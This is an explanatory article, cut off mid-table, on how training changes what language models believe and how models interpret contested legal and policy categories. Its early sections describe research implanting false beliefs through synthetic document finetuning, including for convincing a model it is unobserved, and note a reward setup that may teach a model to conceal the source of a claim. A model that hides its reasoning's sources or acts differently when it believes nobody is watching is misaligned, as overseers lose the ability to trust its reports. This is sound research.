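Some training is meant to change what a model believes. For example, safety researchers want to see how a model behaves when it is convinced that nobody is evaluating it. One way to instill a belief is synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of texts that presuppose a claim and researchers finetune the target model on them as if they were ordinary web pages.

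In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds false beliefs implanted by training. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. In one case, the model learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. For each claim, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true. A language model then used the description to write and revise news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. The usual training set mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with an equal number of real web pages.

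They defined depth of belief by three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- Robustness: the claim survives when the prompt warns the model that its training included something false, when a user asks it to find errors in a text that contains the claim, and when another model argues against it for four turns.
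- Internal resemblance: probes for truth treat the claim as they treat things the model learned in its original training.

The researchers compared the method with the most convincing of 20 system prompts that asserted the claim, and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of the claim but not the rest. It may have been at a disadvantage because it works best on short statements such as "The capital of France is Rome", and the researchers had to split each story into many of these.

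Models given a persuasive prompt used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Giving a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically about its answer made almost no difference. Models merely told to pretend that a claim was true did much worse when asked to scrutinise their reasoning, so the trained models don't seem to be pretending.

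A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the new claim much less in indirect reasoning. Testing only direct recall of the claim therefore can't distinguish a memorised sentence from a belief that affects other answers.

### What do truth probes add?

An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish deep beliefs from shallow ones. After training or prompting, it usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, even though the prompted models gave up their claims when challenged. This fits the role-play experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, in which a probe seemed to follow what the current speaker would assert.

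Slocum and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then searched for a direction that separates true statements from false ones across these topics and 20 others. They always tested the resulting probe on a topic left out of its training, and it identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ends, and three of the five false claims about earlier events.

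The probe's success with the other claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, because the probe may have detected the odd style of the training documents instead. These synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe's direction overlapped with features for how normal a text is.

### Which claims resist?

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. Llama accepted many subtle errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, but its belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Whether the model "believes" the law therefore depends on which test we use.

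The original model's probability for a false answer predicted well whether training would succeed, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Similarly, in Wang's experiments on redefined words, stronger old associations interfered more with new meanings. The high success rate for recent events is less impressive because the original model already tended to give the false answer. The researchers had chosen surprising true events and implanted the claim that they never happened.

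### How deep is a belief that comes from the prompt?

Document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They again used synthetic documents, but the documents covered hundreds or thousands of different claims, and each one followed a tag containing its claim. The model had to learn to treat the tag's contents as established fact.

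The model counted as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. The belief rate for claims it had never seen in training rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. An appendix gives a somewhat lower rate, 76% after 4,000 claims, for answers that never mention the prompt. On questions about a claim's consequences, the model came close to models trained on that claim alone.

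But these beliefs were easier to reverse by challenging the model. In one test, the user first objected that reliable sources disagree, then claimed to have checked them and told the model to correct itself. The model maintained its claim more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on the claim itself. It also did worse on questions that presupposed the truth, such as one about ferry routes from New York's Atlantic coast when the tag had placed the city in the Himalayas.

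A likely reason is that the claim exists only in the prompt, where the user's objections also count as evidence. A model trained on 10,000 documents about one claim has that claim in its weights, and a user can't supply comparable evidence in two messages.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. When the original model received a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the newly trained model, they appeared about as rarely as in a model trained on that one claim. The lens therefore revealed no doubt, even though the belief was easier to dislodge. Doubt could still be present in a form other than such words.

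Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the tag raised the belief rate further, almost to the level of single-claim training on some tests. However, the reward was nearly the same as the measure of success, so the model may have learned only to hide where it got the claim. A model can follow a claim without believing it. After the document training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of claims but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

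### Adding a concept with a new word

Developers can also give a model a new concept without changing its existing weights. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) introduces neologism learning, a method that adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for it. A prompt that doesn't contain the new word therefore produces exactly the same activations as before. The new word also has no prior meaning to interfere, unlike "doctor" redefined as "forest".

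Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment in which researchers trained an embedding for a new word, "~concept", in Gemma-3-4B. The training examples paired requests ending with "Give me a ~concept answer" with terse one-sentence replies. The researchers adjusted the embedding until the model tended to produce such replies. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack".

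When the researchers replaced the word with "lack" and asked Gemma for "a lack answer" with a tiramisu recipe, it produced a few clipped words about mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, even though "short" or "concise" would have seemed a better description. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have similar effects on a model. The effect partly carried over to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

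Plug-in evaluation replaces the new word with the model's own description of it, which is a useful check because a fluent description can be wrong. The test can show that a description produces the intended behaviour, but it can miss side effects unless researchers look for them. For example, a "lack answer" might be less accurate as well as shorter. Gemma also used "lack" when it described a different new word, which the researchers had trained on incorrect answers. That description included "a complete lack of understanding" and a lack of coherent answers.

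The method worked for flattery, incorrect answers, text length and some more complex concepts. It probably works best for concepts that the model can already express in its behaviour, since one embedding can only use what the frozen weights compute. It also does not change existing categories, so a developer who wants to change what the model counts as a bird, for instance, would still have to change the weights or repeat the definition in every prompt.

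### Changing a fact and changing a category

Revising a category should change many answers at once and leave many others alone. Suppose a developer wants "bird" to mean any animal that flies:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sparrow a bird? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a penguin a bird? | Yes | No |
| Is a bat a bird? | No | Yes |
| Can a mammal be a bird? | No | Yes |
| Does a penguin have feathers? | Yes | Yes |

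Changing even a single fact in a model affects other facts. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes wanted ripple effects from unwanted ones. If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the athlete's nationality should not.

Direct editing methods such as AlphaEdit and the older ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) struggle with this because of how they work. They treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. The activation for the subject is a key, k, and multiplying it by W gives a value, which carries information about the subject. To replace this value with a new one, v*, the simplest possible edit is

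W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

The value for another subject with key k′ then shifts by (v* − Wk) × (k·k′)/(k·k). If the edited subject's key is (1, 0), a subject with key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The real methods add corrections to reduce this spillover.

An edit to one subject affects another to the extent that their activations overlap, whether or not the answers about the second subject ought to change. An edit to "bird" may change the model's answers about birds in general but leave its answers about bats unchanged, because a question about bats starts from the key for "bat". In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found that overlap between activations at one layer helps predict where ripple effects occur. Across several models and 11,427 facts, their measure's rank correlation with the actual effects was on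 average 62% higher than that of earlier methods.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact turned some correct answers into wrong ones up to five steps away in a chain of connected facts. The distant errors were more persistent in larger models, so we can't assume that making models larger will solve the problem.

Editing a category works less well than editing a fact. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a test that replaces the definition of a concept, such as "publisher", and checks whether the model still treats its old members, such as Victoria University Press, as members. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) ran this test with ROME. The edits succeeded less often than edits to facts and damaged the model's general abilities sooner. The model learned the new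 definition but mostly went on treating the old members as members.

The same obstacle appears when an edit moves something across a major category boundary. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) compares edits such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog" with edits such as "a cat is a kind of plant". Across three models and four editing methods, the more an edit conflicted with the model's existing hierarchy of categories, the less well it worked. A related test, *TAXI* (2024), changes only a subject's category, such as a pit bull's from dog to cat, and checks whether the subject's properties also change.

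Models do represent some of the connections between features that a revised category would need. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) describes a method that changes a word's activations instead of the model's weights. Adding a feature to a concept, such as "is used for chopping wood", also made the model more likely to attribute related features to that concept, while unrelated ones hardly changed. The effect on related features was about ten times as large as the effect of stating the new feature in the prompt. The edit also made the concept's original features match human judgments slightly less well.

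Document finetuning seems more promising than ROME for revising a category, because varied documents can apply the new definition to many members. However, Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and they acknowledge that larger systems of connected beliefs may behave differently. A fair test would leave some members out of the documents. If training on penguins and bats also changed the model's answers about ostriches and bees, it would have revised the category itself.

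Such training may also disturb categories that nobody meant to change. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to label entities as real or fictional, including real ones, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and made-up names such as "the Ondari River". Models finetuned on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The model trained on many claims in tags kept most of this ability, perhaps because its training also included true claims and ordinary questions with no claim in the tag.

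## How consistently do models apply contested categories in law and policy?

Suppose a sign at a park entrance reads "No vehicles in the park", and an ambulance drives in to reach someone who has collapsed. Almost everyone would agree that an ambulance is a vehicle, but many would deny that the rule bans this one, because whoever wrote it was probably thinking of traffic and noise. A skateboard poses a different problem because it is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers it at all.

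A language model's verdict on such cases can depend on its concept of "vehicle", the purpose it attributes to the rule, and the wording of the question. Nearly all studies measure only the model's answers, so they can show that a verdict changed but not whether the model's representation of the category changed with it.

### Why do courts ask for ordinary meaning?

*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the park rule to explain legal interpretation, in which a judge often has to decide what a category covers before applying it to the facts. Many US judges begin with the text's ordinary meaning, which is how the public would understand it today or would have understood it when it became law. They hope this makes interpretation rigorous and objective. Critics reply that the principles judges use are loose enough to support almost any outcome.

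Judges usually look for the ordinary meaning of a word by consulting their own sense of the language and dictionaries, and occasionally surveys or large collections of text. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful method (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Prompting from the bench*). Polls are slow and expensive, and in 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom tried asking chatbots instead.

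Newsom's first case concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and whose insurance covered "landscaping". Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of that word. In a later case, about a robber's sentence, the question was whether threatening someone with a gun counts as having "physically restrained" them. Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text as varied as novels, dissertations, gossip and comment threads. By the second case, he recommended them only as an aid alongside dictionaries.

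In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) urge judges not to accept a chatbot's account of a word's meaning without question. One objection is that using a word differs from describing its use. A gardener may apply "landscaping" correctly every day and still define it badly. A chatbot's answer about what the word means probably draws much more on dictionaries and online discussions of language than on sentences in which people used the word.

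### How much does the wording of the question matter?

Purushothama and colleagues tested models on 138 short insurance disputes, which other researchers had written based on real policies. In one, a car accident damages a satellite navigation system, and the policy covers "accessories" in the car. More than 1,300 American native English speakers had already judged whether the policies covered the losses, with about 30 answers per dispute.

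The researchers gave the disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, some base and some instruction-tuned. Each model answered every dispute in nine question forms that call for the same information. The table lists each form and the verdict that would result if a model always answered "yes" or chose option A.

| Form of the question | Verdict from a model that always picks "yes" or "A" |
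|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | Covered |
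| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | Not covered |

Such a model would split five to four on every dispute. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model did so on 129 of the 138 disputes, and it answered "yes" to every dispute when the question was in its most basic form. Its verdicts changed constantly with the wording, but this is not evidence that its concept of "landscaping" shifted, because it may hardly have used the concept at all.

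Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute (15 models and 138 disputes) produced the same verdict in all nine forms. This slightly overstates the inconsistency, because some of the forms would confuse people too. The three that combine agreement or disagreement with a negative, or ask about disagreement, caused over half of the departures from a model's usual verdict. But when Purushothama and colleagues set aside these three and one of the multiple-choice forms, models still gave the same verdict in all five remaining forms on only 33% of items.

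The next table gives results for four of the models. The first column of figures shows the share of answers that went against the model's most common verdict on the same dispute, calculated from the published counts. The highest possible value is 44%. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers explained by the model's leaning towards "covered", using the form of the question that fitted best. The last column shows how often that leaning predicted the majority's verdict, using a cut-off the researchers chose based on the human answers.

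| Model | Answers against its own usual verdict | Best R² | Majority verdicts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 0.01 | 38% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 23% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 29% | 0.52 | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 0.60 | 83% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama was more consistent than the 70-billion-parameter one, but in the basic form it answered "not covered" to all 138 disputes. Consistency has little value if the verdict doesn't depend on the case. Always guessing "covered" would have matched the majority on 61% of the disputes, so the smaller models added almost nothing over that baseline.

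Purushothama and colleagues call the fit with human judgments moderate at best. This slightly understates GPT-4's fit, since an R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The bigger problems for a court are that GPT-4 still disagreed with the majority's verdict about one time in six, and that the fit depended heavily on the wording. In one form of the question, the 70-billion-parameter Llama leaned towards "covered" more often in cases where people leaned against it. A lawyer could try several wordings and show the judge only the one that produced the desired answer.

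Some of the errors may come from how the models were compared with people. In one insurance dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", which only 17% of people chose. However, the prompt asked GPT-4 how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub plausibly is one. People may have rejected the claim because paint isn't water.

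### Are the leading models more reliable?

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgments on similar disputes and tested GPT-5. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to changes of wording, but its verdicts still didn't match people's well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos conclude from both studies that the leading models are less sensitive to wording than small ones and agree with people to some extent, but can still give an implausible answer to a yes/no question.

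A model whose answers change less when a question is reworded can still be swayed in other ways. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models misleading legal citations and scored how well each kept to its existing knowledge, with higher scores being better. Llama-3.1 scored 78.2%, while the much larger reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 43.1%. The paper suggests that training on long chains of reasoning makes models better at rationalising whatever the prompt contains. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional arguments and found that features irrelevant to the logic heavily influenced their verdicts. Fewer than 70% of their answers were correct, and the open reasoning models did worse than some mid-sized models without reasoning.

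These findings are compatible with GPT-5's steadiness. Rewording a question doesn't change its content, so a model that works through the problem can treat it as the same question. A false citation, however, adds apparent evidence, which has more opportunity to mislead a model that relies heavily on its context. In a real dispute, lawyers on both sides would supply plenty of apparent evidence.

### The case for using models

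Supporters of using language models in court think that critics compare the models with an ideal that no judge meets. Martínez tested GPT-4 on questions of ordinary meaning from decided cases. It agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues, who discuss this study, answer that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. This is a good reason not to let a model decide a case, but if judges misread the public just as often, a model could still be useful as one source of evidence.

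Researchers have also used models to simulate surveys. In 2020 Kevin Tobia published a survey that asked more than 2,800 people which of 25 objects, from cars to skateboards, are vehicles. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked an older ChatGPT model such questions 100 times each, arguing that a distribution of replies is better evidence than the single reply the model ranks highest. Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o answer as 2,835 simulated people with realistic demographics and found no statistically significant difference from Tobia's results (p = 0.915).

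A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the answers agree. Kruse used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. If he applied it to the figures for all 25 objects together, the result would be the same even if the simulation had swapped the figures for skateboards and aeroplanes. Tobia's results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, so simulated surveys would be more convincing on words that nobody has yet surveyed.

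*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. Critics had objected that no experiment could show a model's interpretation to be correct, because nobody can know a text's true legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman responded with cases that had a known answer. They hid a negotiated clause from a real contract, described an event that would trigger it, and asked readers to predict what the clause provided. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models, using only the rest of the contract, were right 88% of the time.

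The models' predictions depended partly on the contract's wording, not only on standard terms. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract, the predictions shifted accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about a third of the models' success came from the specific language and the rest from general expectations about such deals. They propose that courts treat predictions as evidence that either side can challenge, and suggest that parties could name a model in the contract in advance.

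This is strong evidence that models can recover what particular people wrote, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether the park rule covers an ambulance. Someone had written each hidden clause, whereas whoever wrote the park rule may never have thought about ambulances, in which case there is no hidden answer to recover. Arbel and Hoffman expect that models could also predict many terms the parties might have written but didn't. But accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual, and if unusual deals lead to more disputes, the 88% figure overstates how well models would do in court.

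*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes two gaps in the case for using models. The first is reliability, since small changes can alter the answer. The second, which the paper calls epistemic, is whether the answers measure what users think they measure. GPT-5's results suggest that better models may close much of the first gap but leave the second open.

### One answer where several are reasonable

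Two park wardens could agree on all the facts about an ambulance and still disagree about whether a rule against vehicles in the park bans it, because one follows the rule's wording and the other its purpose. A model that replies "Yes, ambulances are vehicles, so the rule bans them" has picked the first reading without mentioning the second. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this ambiguity collapse, in which a term supports several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have over the choice.

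Gur-Arieh and colleagues' definition covers terms with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It also covers terms with one meaning but an unclear boundary, such as "tall". It excludes words with only one sensible meaning in context, so a model that reads "bank" as a riverbank in a sentence about fishing has not collapsed anything. They also don't object to every choice of a single reading, since models often have to choose one to be useful.

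People and institutions also routinely settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because one model's choice reaches an enormous number of users, who often take its answer as final, and because nobody signs the decision or hears an appeal. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book. The district still made the decision, but ChatGPT largely determined what counted as a depiction, and a parent who disagreed could not ask it to defend its standard.

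Some of the harms listed in the paper concern the answer itself. The user may never learn that other readings exist, or the model may label a doubtful case as definitely as a clear one. Other harms build up over time, as when many institutions rely on models that all resolve a term the same way. Vague wording can also help people cooperate. A town council might agree on "no vehicles" because its members never had to decide whether that includes ambulances. The paper's argument is conceptual, and its examples show that these harms are possible but don't measure how common they are.

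### Consistent, popular or candid?

Suppose 60% of people think the park rule bans the ambulance and 40% think it doesn't. Models could respond in several ways:

| The model's behaviour | Consistent? | Agrees with the majority? | Reports the disagreement accurately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "banned" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always answers "not banned" | Yes | No | No |
| Answers "banned" in 60% of conversations | No | 60% of the time | Only to someone who asks many times |
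| Always reports that 95% of people would say "banned" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always reports a 60–40 split and explains both readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two models would score perfectly on a test that rewords the question. Of the two, only the second would fail a test that compares its verdict with the majority's. Consistency, agreement with people and faithful reporting of disagreement are therefore separate goals, and improving one can harm another. Training the third model to give the same verdict every time would turn it into the first, removing the variation that was the only sign of the 40% who disagree.

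People also sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a 60–40 split may include some people who are unsure. A faithful report is still needed, but it should take this possibility into account.

Real models resemble the first two rows on some questions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law might judge by what is "reasonable", such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times.

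The models' answers broadly fell within the human range but were less spread out on most questions. One question asked how much a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park. People's answers typically differed from the human median by $75, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24 hours. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as reasonable care, which calls for judgment in each case. Patel and colleagues found that models sometimes turned a standard into a rule.

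On some questions the models agreed with one another but not with people. The median person thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. The models came from six companies, so a court that consulted several of them might expect more independent opinions than it would get. However, the models varied more than people on how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal. Their median answer was 90 days, and the human median was 10.

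Legal experiments on other topics show that a model can agree with people about which factors matter but misjudge how much they matter. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models, like laypeople, gave social norms more weight than economic considerations when judging negligence, but often overstated or understated such effects. An earlier study that used the 138 insurance disputes found that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, overestimated how much people would agree, although a few examples in the prompt reduced the error.

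The design of these tests probably causes part of the collapse. Patel and colleagues told models to give a number without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues allowed models only "yes" or "no" as a verdict, whereas the people who judged the same disputes could also choose "can't decide". Models sometimes use such an option sensibly. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026), people and models answering questions about court opinions could reply that the answer was unknown or hard to say, and models did so more often on questions that divided the three human annotators.

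For most of the models in that study, the most common kind of disagreement with people was declining to commit to an answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was choosing the opposite answer. These three are among the most recent models in the study, so we shouldn't assume that more capable models will be more candid about doubtful cases. However, the finding is only about the kinds of disagreement, and doesn't show that these three disagreed with people more often.

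### Rules written for models

AI developers train models to follow written principles, and they often use another model to judge whether a response complies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested whether five such models agreed when applying the same rule to the same response. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two of these rules, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. One calls for responses that "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other concerns equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

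Requiring all five judges to agree is a demanding test. If each judge independently found that responses complied 90% of the time, at least one would dissent in 41% of scenarios. A rate of 85% indicates much more serious disagreement, about what we would expect if each judge independently found compliance only two-thirds of the time. The scenarios may have been harder than everyday conversations, but when a rule is this open, much of what it requires depends on which model applies it.

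The judges also gave verdicts after being told to read rules broadly or narrowly. Without such instructions, most judges' verdicts were closer to those they gave under the broad reading, but this depended on the rule as well as the judge. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change which responses pass, even if the rule's wording stays the same. A developer with a single judge would not see the problem, because that judge might apply its own reading consistently.

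Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work showing that different models apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech". Two platforms could publish identical content moderation policies but remove different posts because they use different models to enforce them.

### Do changing verdicts mean changing concepts?

The LessWrong post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* describes probes trained to predict, from a model's activations, which verdict it is leaning towards as it reasons through a court case. The leaning was measured by interrupting the reasoning early. Attention probes, which learn which tokens to draw on, succeeded even in highly ambiguous cases, while other kinds of probe failed.

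A probe can thus decode which verdict the model is leaning towards before the model finishes reasoning. But the probe may not be detecting the category the verdict depends on. The model could lean towards "banned" because it represents ambulances as vehicles, because it interprets rules strictly, or because the question's wording makes "yes" more likely.

Researchers could separate these causes by fitting a probe for "vehicle" on clear cases, such as cars and non-vehicles like chairs, and applying it while the model answers questions about ambulances and skateboards in all nine forms. If the answers changed but the probe's scores didn't, the wording would probably be affecting how the model turns its concept into an answer. If the scores changed too, the wording might be affecting the concept itself, although researchers would need neutral items to rule out a general shift in the activations.

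## Can a provisional category be made precise enough for high-stakes decisions?

Provisional categories such as "vehicle" and "landscaping" work for ordinary cases, but their boundaries are unsettled and people may revise them later. This does little harm in conversation, where speakers can explain what they meant, but it matters much more when a fine or an insurance claim depends on the classification. An institution can usually make a category precise enough for one such decision. The precision needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and a definition that works today may fail on a case nobody foresaw.

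### Why is there no obvious place to draw the line?

A one-day-old human being is a child, and one more day never seems to end anyone's childhood. Applying the second claim repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a person who is 36,500 days old, or about 100 years, is still a child. Rejecting that claim blocks the conclusion but seems to imply that childhood ends on one exact day. This version of the sorites paradox comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. The original, from the fourth century BCE, concerned grains of wheat and heaps.

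Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, surveys the main responses, including these three:

- Epistemicism accepts that there is an exact day but holds that nobody can find out which one it is.
- Many-valued logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so "she is a child" gradually becomes less true as she grows up.
- Supervaluationism considers every acceptable way of making the word precise. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

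Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "child" are the 13th, 16th and 18th birthdays. Then "a ten-year-old is a child" is true, while "a 17-year-old is a child" is neither true nor false. But "childhood ends on some exact day" is also true, because every cut-off is an exact day. Dinis notes that this looks like a step back towards epistemicism. The problem with many-valued logic is that it seems to replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many.

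None of these theories supplies a cut-off that an official could use. They differ mainly in what they imply about an official who picks one. Epistemicism implies that she may have picked the wrong day, while supervaluationism implies that she chose one of several days that the word's meaning allows.

In practice, it matters whether further inquiry could settle a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who is a borderline case of "obese" to someone who can only look at him. If weighing and measuring him would settle the question, he is only a relative borderline case. If no possible inquiry would settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, and someone has to decide how to classify him instead of gathering more facts.

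### Replacing a concept with a more exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, rather than looking for a hidden boundary in the old one. He called this method explication and judged the replacement by how well it serves a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap lists four criteria, all matters of degree. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one for its intended uses, fruitful in theory or research, and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

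The new concept can be similar to the old one without covering the same cases. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they reclassified a case that ordinary speakers had thought clear, because the new concept of fish was more useful in biology. Explication can also replace a category with a measurement, such as replacing "warm" with a temperature in degrees.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once stated exactly. His answer works less well in law. A council can replace "vehicle" with a more exact term when it writes a new rule, but a judge who does so when applying an existing rule risks deciding the case under a rule the council never made.

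### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even an exact definition can fail to settle a new kind of case. Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in 1945, and Shapiro and Roberts explain it with his examples in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). If an animal that looks and purrs like a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, nothing in our use of the word "cat" would determine whether the word still applied. Similarly, our use of the word "gold" doesn't determine whether it applies to a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

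Some cases of this kind have actually happened. The word "mother" was not vague, but reproductive technology made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child.

Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because we can't close a gap before we know where it is. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for assuming that only definitions draw boundaries and for failing to separate what a word means from what we can know. Examples and settled practice can draw boundaries too, but the people who choose the examples can't foresee every case either.

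The rule against vehicles in the park comes from a debate about how often such difficulties arise in law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* connects this view with Rosch's prototype theory.

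According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart was answering legal scholars who thought law was highly indeterminate because they focused on difficult appeals. We could make the same mistake when judging language models. Insurance disputes are harder than routine claims, so a model's inconsistency on 138 disputes probably overstates its inconsistency in everyday use.

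Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent, imagined that patriots wanted to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Schauer explains that this example challenges the core of the rule rather than the penumbra, because Fuller held that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. A more precise definition of "vehicle" may settle whether roller skates count, but it won't settle whether the rule should exclude the truck.

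### How precise is precise enough?

Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither needs the other's classification. Shapiro and Roberts say that we make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand, although some open texture may remain. When a model makes the same decision many times, we can estimate how much instability remains and what its consequences are.

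All the numbers in the following example are invented. A model sorts 10,000 insurance claims, of which 5% are borderline. Rewording the question flips 20% of the borderline verdicts and 0.5% of the clear ones. The expected number of unstable verdicts is

500 × 0.20 + 9,500 × 0.005 = 100 + 47.5 = 147.5.

The table compares several ways to reduce this number. The last row shows the result if the model identifies only 80% of the borderline claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the clear ones.

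| Arrangement | Claims that people decide | Unstable verdicts by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 0 | about 148 |
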